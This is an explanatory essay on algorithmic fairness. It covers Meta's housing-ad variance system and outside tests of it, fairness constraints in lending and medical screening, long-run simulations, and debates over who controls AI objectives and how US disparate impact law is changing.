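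Suppose women account for 55% of eligible views but 40% of the views of an advert for a flat. Men then account for 45% of eligible views and 60% of the advert's views. Each difference is 15 points, so the variance is ½ × (15 + 15), or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the advert's views from men to women to match the eligible audience. For race, the calculation uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Users state their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

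The system changes the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. In the earlier example, a careers advertisement lost the auctions for women to a clothes shop. It would win those auctions if the system multiplied its bid for women by a little more than 1.5. The system could also reduce the imbalance by lowering the bid for men from 20 cents a click. Below 15 cents, the advertisement would lose the auctions for men as well.

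A machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the variance, but not the user's sex or race. Advertisers are not told how the system has changed their bids or their costs.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance had to stay within a limit, measured over four-month periods.

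| Limit on variance | Advertisements with at least 300 views | Advertisements with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance. Meta pays Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from figures Meta supplies, but it runs no test advertisements and receives no information about costs.

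Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could meet these targets without giving people fairer access to housing, because the formula counts views rather than people. If men and women had equal shares of eligible views, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero.

The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues found that among about 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race by adjusting only the smaller advertisements, leaving most views unaffected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this.

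### What the system did in practice

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same advertisement twice, once with the system and once without. The system switches on when an advertiser declares that an advertisement is about housing. Running a real housing advertisement without declaring it would have broken Meta's rules, so they used advertisements for other things, such as golf, a hair product and two universities, and declared one copy of each to be about housing. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for a day. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

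The system did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

But across all 36 pairs, the system reduced the average number of people who saw an advertisement by 9.8% and raised the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. Measured by how many people a given budget can reach, the price of fairness was about 1.11. The burden fell on the advertisers, who reached fewer people with the same budget, and on the people who no longer saw their advertisements.

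The test has some weaknesses. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on. This may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were. They also showed the two copies to different people so that the copies would not compete with each other, but the copies may then have faced different rival bids. They repeated each comparison on three audiences to reduce this problem.

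Meta's voluntary version for jobs and credit was much weaker. Without the system, Black users made up 60–65% of the hair advertisement's views. When the researchers declared it a housing advertisement, the share fell to 43–44%, close to the estimated target of 42%. When they declared it a job or credit advertisement, the share was still 55–60%.

The court's oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement would then no longer oblige Meta to meet the housing targets either. The results for jobs and credit suggest that a company may keep such a system running but reduce its effect.

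### Levelling down

The settlement limits differences between groups' shares of an advertisement's views, so Meta could halve the number of people in every group who see the advertisement without changing the variance. It could also comply by levelling down, showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group and no more in the other.

The hair advertisement shows that this can happen in practice. Without the system, Meta showed the advertisement disproportionately to Black users and women. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In another, one group lost many views without a corresponding gain for the other.

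The philosopher Derek Parfit popularised the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If equality matters in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find absurd. Levelling down is easier to defend when people compete for the same thing. If fewer men see an advertisement for a flat, the women who see it have a better chance of getting the flat. This defence fails if fewer women see the advertisement too, and it does not apply to information that everyone could use.

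A regulator can rule out levelling down by adding another constraint. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the system not reduce total views, and measuring variance by people reached instead of views. They also suggest that Meta could change how it prices these advertisements so that it bears part of the cost.

### Splitting the budget

They also tested a simpler alternative, in which they did not let Meta adjust the bids but split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of the 36 comparisons with Meta's system, splitting the budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. At least some of the extra cost of Meta's system therefore comes from its design and not from fairness itself.

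Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, however. In the earlier example, where men cost 10 cents each to reach and women 15 cents, an advertiser that spent $50 on each group would reach 500 men and 333 women. Reaching 400 of each would take $40 for men and $60 for women. This equal split still has a price of 1.25, because the same $100 could reach 1,000 men instead of 800 people.

Advertisers usually cannot do this themselves for housing, job or credit ads, because the platforms forbid targeting by sex or race. Meta could do it for them, since it already estimates users' race for its own system and offers other tools that divide budgets automatically.

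### A trial with a state agency

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting on Google with the state agency that helps people starting businesses. The agency ran two campaigns, each with a budget of about $65 a day. One aimed for as many clicks as possible, and the other for "conversions", meaning a second click on something useful on the agency's website. The original campaigns ran for 31 weeks in 2024, and the trial ran for six weeks in early 2025.

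Google labels each user as male, female or unknown. Advertisers can target men or women but cannot target unknown users separately, so splitting a campaign between men and women leaves unknown users out. Earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, and a public agency has good reason to include them. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns: one for women and one for men and unknown users, then one for men and one for women and unknown users. They split the budget equally within each pair.

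The table gives men's share of the views among users whom Google had labelled male or female. The agency wanted 50%.

| Aim of the campaign | Original | Men or women only | Unknown users included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

In the clicks campaign, targeting men and women separately removed more than half of the imbalance. At the scale of the original campaign, it would have shown the advertisement to over 4,000 more women. Including unknown users would have reached only about 400 more, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the conversions campaign, separate targeting turned a small imbalance in favour of women into a larger one in favour of men, while including unknown users brought the share close to 50%.

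An equal split of the money did not always produce an equal audience, because women cost more to reach. When Corpus and Koenecke targeted the sexes separately in the clicks campaign, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the views. To get an equal audience, the agency would have had to spend more on women than on men, and to keep adjusting the amounts as prices changed.

Both kinds of split cost more per view than the original campaigns, and targeting men or women alone cost the most. This does not contradict the result from Meta, because Imana and colleagues compared budget splitting with Meta's own system, not with ordinary delivery. The trial is weaker evidence than a side-by-side test, because prices and users' behaviour may have changed between 2024 and 2025.

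When each view costs more, a public agency must either spend more of taxpayers' money or tell fewer people about the help on offer. Corpus and Koenecke advise agencies to consider whether advertising online is worth the money. The state of Georgia spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta advertisements for a health insurance programme and still missed its enrolment target. Outside evaluators recommended working with public libraries and religious organisations instead.

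## Whether fairness constraints help the people they are meant for

A fairness constraint can cost a firm money without benefiting the group that regulators wanted to protect. When the lender in the original example has to approve 60% of each group, group B gets twice as many loans as before. This helps group B only if the extra borrowers end up better off. Most fairness constraints limit differences in decisions between groups, so a lender can comply without knowing how its loans affect borrowers.

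### Improvement, stagnation and decline

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, add this missing step to a simple model of lending. Repaying a loan raises a person's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged. They measure the average change in score across the whole group, including the people who got no loan, and call a rise improvement, no change stagnation, and a fall decline.

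In their tests, repaying added 75 points and defaulting took away 150. If an applicant's chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change in score is

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*).

For an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying, this is 63.75 − 22.5, a gain of 41.25 points, and for one with a 60% chance it is 45 − 60, a loss of 15. The borrower breaks even at a two-thirds chance of repaying, and the lender in the loan example breaks even only at 90%.

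| Chance of repaying | Lender's expected result | Borrower's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Profit | Rises |
| Between 67% and 90% | Loss | Rises |
| Below 67% | Loss | Falls |

Jabbari and Wang call people in the middle row "investment candidates". A constraint helps group B when it leads the lender to approve more of these candidates, and does harm when the extra loans go to people in the bottom row. In the original example, B's weaker applicants have an 85% chance of repaying, so they belong in the middle row. B's average score rises by 19.1 points with the 30 loans made under the profit rule, and by 31.5 points with 60 loans.

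Liu and colleagues assume that a loan is riskier for the bank than for the borrower, because the bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Under that assumption, a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption can fail if interest is very high. Suppose a lender earns 60 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default. Even without a fairness constraint, it would lend to an applicant with a 63% chance of repaying, because it expects to earn 4.5, although the applicant's score would fall by 8.25 points on average.

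### Too many loans for a small group

Now suppose group B is in a worse position. Of its 100 applicants, 8 have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 92 have a 60% chance. The outcome depends on how many applicants the lender approves, starting with those most likely to repay.

| Loans to B | Change in B's average score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +5.1 | Improvement |
| 42 | 0 | Stagnation |
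| 60 | −2.7 | Decline |

If group A also has 100 applicants, the lender will meet demographic parity by approving 8 people in each group rather than by giving B 60 loans, because a loan to a 60% applicant costs it 30, while refusing a strong applicant in A costs only 5. If A instead has 1,000 applicants, 600 of them strong, lowering A's approval rate by one percentage point means refusing ten strong applicants, at a cost of 50, while raising B's rate by one point still costs 30. The lender therefore approves 60% of both groups, and B's average score falls. Liu and colleagues prove that parity can harm a disadvantaged group in this way when the group is a small enough part of the population.

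"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also applied its model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates for both groups, lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times as much, the average did not fall, because the bank also approved fewer white applicants and could match their approval rate with fewer risky loans to Black applicants. The study used real scores but assumed how much a repayment or default would change them.

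In both cases, the bank avoided this harm if it instead gave eventual repayers in each group the same chance of a loan. That constraint is not always safer. Suppose 20 people in B have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 80 have a 5% chance. The profit rule approves only 20% of B, compared with 60% of A, but it approves 83% of B's eventual repayers and 63% of A's. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise the repayers' approval rates is to refuse about five of B's strong applicants.

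*The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that the credit score in this model is a proxy for financial well-being. A loan that lowers someone's score may have paid for an urgent operation, and a borrower may have raised her score by going without things she needed.

### Stricter limits that leave both groups worse off

When a lender can set a separate threshold for each group, demographic parity never reduces lending to the group with the lower approval rate. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that this guarantee can fail when the lender applies one formula to everyone. They studied a common type of model that gives each personal detail a weight, adds up the results and approves everyone above a cut-off. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the favourable decision.

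Tightening the fairness limit changes the model's weights, which shifts many people's scores, and the engineers cannot choose which people get a different decision. Sometimes a tighter limit makes the model fit the data less well but changes nobody's decision. Other times, someone loses a favourable decision and nobody gains one. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and a stricter limit lowers these rates to 50% and 28%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 22, so the new model counts as fairer, although both groups get fewer loans.

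Preferring the new model would violate the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics that a planner should not choose an outcome that is worse for everyone. Hu and Chen found such cases when predicting incomes in American census data, with men and women as the groups. Their proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. They also count every favourable decision as a benefit, but in Liu and colleagues' model, a group could be better off with fewer loans if the people who lost them were likely to default.

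### Screening for diabetes

Medical screening is a useful case because the patient's interest is fairly clear. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 people in an American health survey. Finding the disease early helps patients manage it, but a test takes time and costs them money. Earlier research suggested that screening usually benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%.

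A model that used age, body mass index and race put 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients above that threshold. Screening everyone above it would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. This policy therefore violates both demographic parity and equal error rates. The table shows the thresholds that would satisfy each measure.

| Policy | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients |
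|---|---|---|
| Screen those who benefit | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Equal shares of missed cases | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Under either constraint, doctors would test some white patients for whom the test does more harm than good, and would fail to test some Asian patients who need it. Screening is not scarce, so leaving those Asian patients untested benefits nobody.

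Removing race from the model causes similar mistakes. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race estimates a risk of about 1.15%, but the true risk is close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one they did not need. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the same problem in criminal justice. Tools that ignore sex tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending, so courts may jail women who are much less dangerous than their scores suggest.

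They accept that there are reasons to leave race out. Using it might encourage false beliefs about innate differences between races, and many minority patients already distrust the health system. They object to imposing the rule without acknowledging the harm it does to patients.

The example also depends on good data. Everyone in the survey had a blood test, so the data included undiagnosed cases of diabetes. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A clinic with only its own records might not notice this error.

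### Rides to court

The argument for a constraint is stronger when people compete for something scarce. Americans who miss a court date risk arrest and jail, and many miss it because they have no transport. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides for residents due in court, 5,000 of them Black and 5,000 white. As in Boston, Black residents lived further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more.

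Spending the money to maximise court appearances produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents, who found it harder to reach the court. Giving them half of the rides produced 710 extra appearances. The ratio of the two totals, called the price of fairness, was about 1.03.

The researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans. Only 19% chose the policy with the most court appearances. The most common choice was an equal split, and on average people wanted 55% of the rides to go to Black residents. The sample was small, and respondents did not necessarily risk jail for missing a court date, but the answers suggest that many people will accept a somewhat worse total for a more equal distribution. The diabetes example has no such trade-off, because both groups end up worse off.

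### Refusing the best applicants

Predictive parity can produce an even stranger result, because it requires equal average repayment but does not specify which people the lender should approve.

Suppose group A has 1,000 applicants, each with a 92% chance of repaying. Group B has 100, of whom 40 have a 98% chance and 60 have a 92% chance. Lending to any of them would be profitable. But if the lender approves everyone, 92% of borrowers in A will repay and 94.4% in B, which violates predictive parity. The lender cannot raise A's average, so it has to lower B's. The most profitable way to do this is to refuse the 40 best applicants in B. That reduces profit by 320, while giving up its business with A would reduce it by 2,000.

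Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, prove that when a lender must equalise average repayment between two groups' borrowers, the most profitable way to comply can be to refuse one group's best applicants. In their artificial example, that group is a tenth the size of the other and has the higher repayment rate, so it is not the disadvantaged group. When the two groups were the same size, the lender instead complied by setting a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group. Baumann and colleagues expect this second result to be common in practice, because under a single threshold the disadvantaged group's borrowers often repay less on average, and refusing more of its applicants closes that gap.

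A regulator could forbid lenders from refusing someone while approving a less reliable applicant from the same group. In the example above, however, the lender could then satisfy predictive parity only by not lending to one of the groups. Baumann and colleagues also prove that a stricter measure, which requires equal averages among both refused and approved applicants, leads lenders to refuse some people while approving less reliable applicants within every group but one.

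### The case for constraints when estimates are unreliable

These examples mostly assume that the decision-maker knows each person's true chances. Constraints are easier to defend when the decision-maker does not know them. Suppose the 70 applicants in group B whom the lender scores at 85% really have a 95% chance of repaying. The lender expects to lose 150 by approving 30 of them to satisfy parity, but it earns 150, and the new borrowers' scores rise by almost 64 points on average. Liu and colleagues prove that a lender lends too little to a group whose scores understate its members' chances of repaying, which makes a constraint more likely to help.

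Lenders can also underestimate a group's risk. Coots and colleagues audited an online lender that did this with Black borrowers. A constraint that increased lending to a group whose risk is underestimated would be more likely to lead to defaults.

Liu and colleagues suggest replacing parity with the direct goal of raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. With a limit of 150, if B's weaker applicants have an 85% chance of repaying, the lender makes 30 extra loans to B and doesn't change its lending to A. If they have a 60% chance, it makes no extra loans. Parity could lead to the same 30 loans in the first case, but in the second it would make the lender either refuse strong applicants in A or make harmful loans to B. The direct goal is therefore at least as good for borrowers in both cases, if the estimates are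 right.

But a lender that wants to avoid unprofitable loans has a reason to exaggerate how much those loans harm borrowers. If it claimed that a default cost a borrower 450 points instead of 150, a loan to an 85% applicant would appear to lower the applicant's score by 3.75 points, and the lender could refuse everyone it wanted to refuse while claiming to protect them. An outsider would need years of data on borrowers to prove the claim wrong. Approval rates are much easier to check, because an auditor with the lender's records only has to count approvals and applications. This is a good reason to keep a crude constraint on approval rates where regulators do not trust the lender, even if a better-informed planner would choose a different rule.

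Better records would reduce the need for this compromise. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that limits unfairness in later outcomes, such as a borrower's savings rate or debt relative to income two years after the decision. The method does not need a formula for how loans affect people, but the lender has to use its existing model to make decisions and then collect these figures.

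### Results over many rounds

Judging a fairness constraint by a single round of lending may be misleading, because the loans made in one round affect who applies in the next. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) found in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* that the same constraints can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending partly on why people's qualifications change.

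*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a credit market of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on American census data in which the men start out richer. Borrowers who repay become wealthier. Men and women apply for loans more often when their own group is richer or has recently had loans approved. An AI lender learns by trial and error, taking into account how its decisions change people's behaviour. The table compares three of its objectives.

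| Objective | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with equal approval of people who would repay | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The constraint on approvals achieved little because the lender soon satisfied it and went back to maximising profit. Men had more money, so they applied about four times as often as women and got about four times as many loans each. Women gradually stopped applying, which did not violate the constraint because it covered only applicants. The constraint on wealth kept working because the wealth gap tended to reopen, but it cost the lender about a third of its profit.

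A maximin version, which aimed to raise the wealth of the poorer group, overshot, with women gaining about ten times as much as men. Profit fell to 1.27 million. The results also depended heavily on the learning method. Under the equal-wealth constraint, a standard method that ignored people's reactions earned only 0.37 million, and women gained about five times as much as men.

The simulation also makes generous lending look safer than it is, because borrowers who default lose nothing. In Liu and colleagues' model, a default harms the borrower twice as much as a repayment helps. If defaults reduced wealth in the simulation, lending to nearly everyone could leave many people poorer.

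Jabbari and Wang's model does include harm from defaults, and in it a lender could also narrow the gap at little long-run cost by investing in people likely to improve. Both models support constraints on how people fare over time much more than they support the more common constraints on approvals.

### Evidence on real outcomes

Little of this evidence follows real people after a fairness constraint has changed a decision about them. Liu and colleagues assumed how credit scores would change, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated who would get a test without measuring whether their health improved. The recent field tests of advertising recorded who saw an advertisement, but not who found a home or started a business.

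Palit and colleagues explain why such studies are difficult. Existing credit records usually come from a single lending rule, so researchers cannot use them to learn how people would have responded to another. Testing for long-term harm in live lending would mean using rules that the researchers expect to fail, which they consider unethical and incompatible with fair-lending law.

That objection is weaker for loans in the middle range, which should help the borrower even though the lender loses money. A lender could offer some of these loans at random and compare the applicants' savings and debts several years later. It would also have to keep track of the people it refused, who have little reason to stay in touch.

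*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a project in which researchers worked with Allegheny County to find people who might need help with their rent. A public agency that already keeps records of the people it serves may be better able than a bank to learn whether its decisions helped them.

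## Who sets the goal, and what makes companies change it

A lender that knew exactly how each loan would affect the borrower could still decide to maximise profit. Better measures of fairness or welfare matter only if the people who control the system choose to use them. Some writers therefore focus more on who has the power to choose the goal than on which goal is best.

### Control of the means of prediction

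Kasy (2025) argues in *The Means of Prediction* that conflicts over AI are between groups of people with different interests. Building an AI system takes data, computing power, expertise and energy. Kasy calls these resources the "means of prediction", echoing Marx's "means of production", and argues that whoever controls them decides what the system maximises.

On this view, a system can do harm while working as its owner intended. Facebook designed its algorithms to maximise engagement and profit. If the algorithms also spread misinformation or damage teenagers' mental health, the harm falls on people outside the company. Kasy thinks describing such harm as an engineering mistake hides a conflict between the company and the public.

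He compares the collection of online data to enclosure, in which landowners turned common land into private property. Millions of people wrote articles, posted photographs and answered strangers' questions online, and a few companies now own the models trained on that work.

Kasy thinks individual rights over data would not give people much control, because a model learns about each person mainly from other people's data. Suppose a lender has the records of 10,000 past customers, and one of them withdraws hers. The lender's model barely changes, and it can still estimate her chance of repaying from the records of people who resemble her. Kasy therefore wants people to govern data collectively.

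He also rejects the idea that AI is too complicated for democratic debate. Citizens need to know what a system maximises, which data it uses and what decisions it can make. He says the choice of learning method matters little because different methods make roughly the same predictions.

That last claim is too strong. Three models in an earlier example earned the lender the same profit but gave group B 15, 30 or 45 loans. Real models usually differ less, but a citizens' panel that set the objective and left the rest to engineers would still have no say over such differences. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026), a review of the book, also suggests that the book may understate the importance of technical matters such as explainability. Someone refused a loan needs to know why in order to challenge the decision.

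It is also unclear how much of the argument is specific to AI. Oil and drug companies also control expensive resources and can profit at other people's expense. The point about data is more distinctive, because a person can refuse to buy a product but cannot stop a lender from judging her by other people's records. The rest would apply to most powerful companies.

Tao adds that the book focuses on predictive AI and leaves open questions about generative AI, which produces text or images, and agents, which carry out tasks. A bank usually sets the whole objective of its lending model. The developer of a language model trains it to predict text and then to give answers people prefer, but a business adds its own instructions and the user sets the task. A public body that chose the developer's objective would control only part of what the system did.

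### Citizens' panels and votes

One remedy Kasy proposes is sortition, drawing citizens by lot to serve on a temporary panel, much like a jury. Another is liquid democracy, in which everyone has a vote on every policy question but can lend it to someone they trust and take it back at any time. He would also extend democracy to workplaces and companies. He argues that because companies pursue profit, reformers need some power over company profits. Workers can get it by striking, customers by leaving and governments by imposing fines.

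Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can judge these questions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries with 36 members in total. After hearing from experts for several days, the jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanations in medical cases. In recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy.

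Making powerful people follow a panel's decisions is harder. In 2019 France chose 150 people by lot to propose climate policies, and President Macron promised to put their proposals forward "without filter". His government later weakened or dropped many of them. A company would have even less reason to comply unless the law required it.

Small groups may also have little influence. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of 12 people has a 28% chance of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve seats for the group, but the majority can still outvote it. In 2020 Californians voted by about 57% to 43% to keep barring the state's universities and agencies from considering race and sex. Public control could therefore lead to a goal that does less for marginalised groups than the one a welfare planner would choose.

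### Design led by the people affected

Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) proposes that the communities a system affects most should lead its design and share in its benefits. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, describes airport body scanners that require the operator to press a button for "male" or "female". The machine compares the traveller with a standard body of that sex, so it often flags trans people as suspicious. An audit that compared men with women could easily miss this problem, but trans designers would probably have noticed it early.

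In practice, participants rarely get so much power. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of participation that rises from manipulation, through consultation, to citizen control. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects consulted participants, but few let them make the main decisions.

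*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes how the donors, volunteers, recipients and staff of a Pittsburgh food charity each built a model of how they would share out donations, weighing factors such as distance and poverty. The models then voted on who should get each donation. The participants considered this process fair, and tests suggested that it would also distribute the food more fairly. But the charity already wanted to help poor people, so nobody had to persuade it to accept less profit.

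In 2023 Anthropic, which has investors, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a language model. A test model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than a comparison model and was about as capable. Anthropic later added one of them, about respecting disability rights, to the principles it used to train Claude 3. The public had some influence, but the company decided how much of the result to adopt.

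### Public and non-profit ownership

Organisations without shareholders can also build AI. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, whose few speakers would be a poor market for a company. A public developer can choose to serve such people, though it still has to fund computing power and staff.

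Removing shareholders does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups. Navy Federal Credit Union is a non-profit American lender owned by its members. CNN reported in 2023 that Navy Federal had approved more than 75% of white applicants for a common type of mortgage in 2022, but less than 50% of Black applicants. This was the widest gap among the 50 largest mortgage lenders. Navy Federal replied that the public data left out important information, such as credit scores. Even if the missing information explains the whole gap, a non-profit lender that refuses people who are unlikely to repay will pass on existing inequality much as a bank does.

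Some AI companies limit their investors' control. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its non-profit board still controlled the business when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board could legally overrule commercial interests, but it depended on employees who could quit, and many of them owned a stake in the company.

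In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors. Under the law of Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. A rejected job applicant cannot sue on this basis, so the structure gives directors more freedom without making them answerable to the people their systems are used to assess.

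### Appeals, institutions and tools that work

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that the movement for fair algorithms has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. Narayanan, who wrote a fairness textbook with Barocas and Hardt, now thinks the field asks too narrow a question. Even if COMPAS had made the same errors for Black and white defendants, someone would still have to justify jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed.

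Hiring software illustrates Narayanan's point about validity, or whether a tool measures what it is supposed to measure. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. A tool that scored people at random would satisfy demographic parity but would not predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, a tool called Retorio gave the candidate a much higher score.

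Employers use these tools mainly for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. Poorer applicants therefore bear most of the burden of performing for a machine. A fairness measure applied to one tool at a time cannot detect this.

New York City's experience supports his doubts about audits. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish an annual bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Employers can largely decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. The law also does not require them to show that a tool works.

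Narayanan puts more weight on procedural protections, such as an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal to someone who can change the decision. Companies have resisted these more than statistical fixes, because each appeal takes staff time that automation was supposed to save. Some vendors sell a tool as fully automatic, then point to the small print about human review when the tool makes mistakes.

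He also wants researchers to study whole institutions. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because of the scores themselves. Within each county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the difference between counties.

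Other disputes are political. In 2016, reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. The company said it had chosen these areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks that the public should decide how far a retailer must make up for past injustice, and that scholars should try to persuade people instead of hiding the choice in a formula. He accepts that redistribution is unpopular in the United States.

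His argument also raises a problem for Kasy's plan to let citizens choose the objective. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials often discover what they value only by comparing specific policies. If citizens were asked to set an abstract welfare weight, they might choose a number and then dislike the loans it produced. A panel would probably do better to compare the loans and profits each rule would produce.

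But appeals cannot replace comparisons between groups. The 70 weaker applicants in group B had accurate scores, so appeals that checked the facts would confirm every refusal. The patients whom the American health algorithm passed over were unlikely to know they had a score, let alone appeal against it. Researchers found the problem by comparing Black and white patients.

### Companies that changed under pressure

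Narayanan gives three examples of organisations that responded to concerns about discrimination. Meta introduced a system for adjusting who sees housing advertisements, Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool, and a British police force changed a tool that had flagged too many people from poor areas. He thinks they acted only because outsiders were watching and, where necessary, sued or threatened to sue. He credits the fairness movement with keeping up that pressure.

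Meta is the clearest example of what makes a company change. Civil rights groups sued, researchers measured the skew, and the federal housing department charged the company with discrimination in 2019, but Meta agreed to a numerical limit on the skew only when it settled with the Justice Department in 2022. Its voluntary version for jobs and credit corrected much less of the skew, which suggests the legal obligation mattered.

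Amazon's case is weaker evidence that outside pressure makes companies change. Reuters revealed the tool in 2018 and reported that Amazon had disbanded the team behind it by early 2017. Fear of scandal or lawsuits may have influenced that decision, but the tool also recommended unqualified people, almost at random. This fits Narayanan's argument about validity, because a company has its own reasons to drop software that doesn't work.

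The British example has nothing to do with profit, and shows only that a public body can respond to criticism too.

Two other cases suggest that the effort or loss involved affects a company's willingness to change its goal. The developer of the health algorithm was willing to test a better target, which needed only data it already had, whereas Upstart declined its monitor's approach because it expected the change to reduce accuracy. These are a few well-known cases, so they cannot show how often pressure fails.

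### The American retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact law has been the main legal reason for an American company to look for a model with smaller group differences. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), that aims to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible". Under the order, federal agencies must give such cases low priority and review pending ones within 45 days and existing court settlements within 90, and the Attorney General must look for grounds to challenge similar state laws.

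The order's main argument is that firms afraid of lawsuits will balance their decisions by race, which is itself discrimination. The Supreme Court expressed a similar worry about quotas in 2015, although it upheld disparate impact claims in housing. But the order's claim that unequal outcomes create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination is exaggerated, because a company can defend a practice by showing a business need for it.

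The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objects that the government is pushing agencies to drop cases and to ask courts to lift settlements that earlier plaintiffs won. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide collective case to go ahead on the claim that Workday's hiring software disadvantages older applicants.

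Credit law has changed more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and the CFPB writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B included an "effects test", which applied disparate impact to lending. The version in force since 21 July 2026 states that the Act contains no such test.

The CFPB says the change clarifies the statute. NCLC, which is helping to challenge the rule in court, replies that regulators and judges had read the statute the other way for decades, and that Congress had amended it several times without objecting. According to Venable, the bureau had already told Congress that it was no longer using disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

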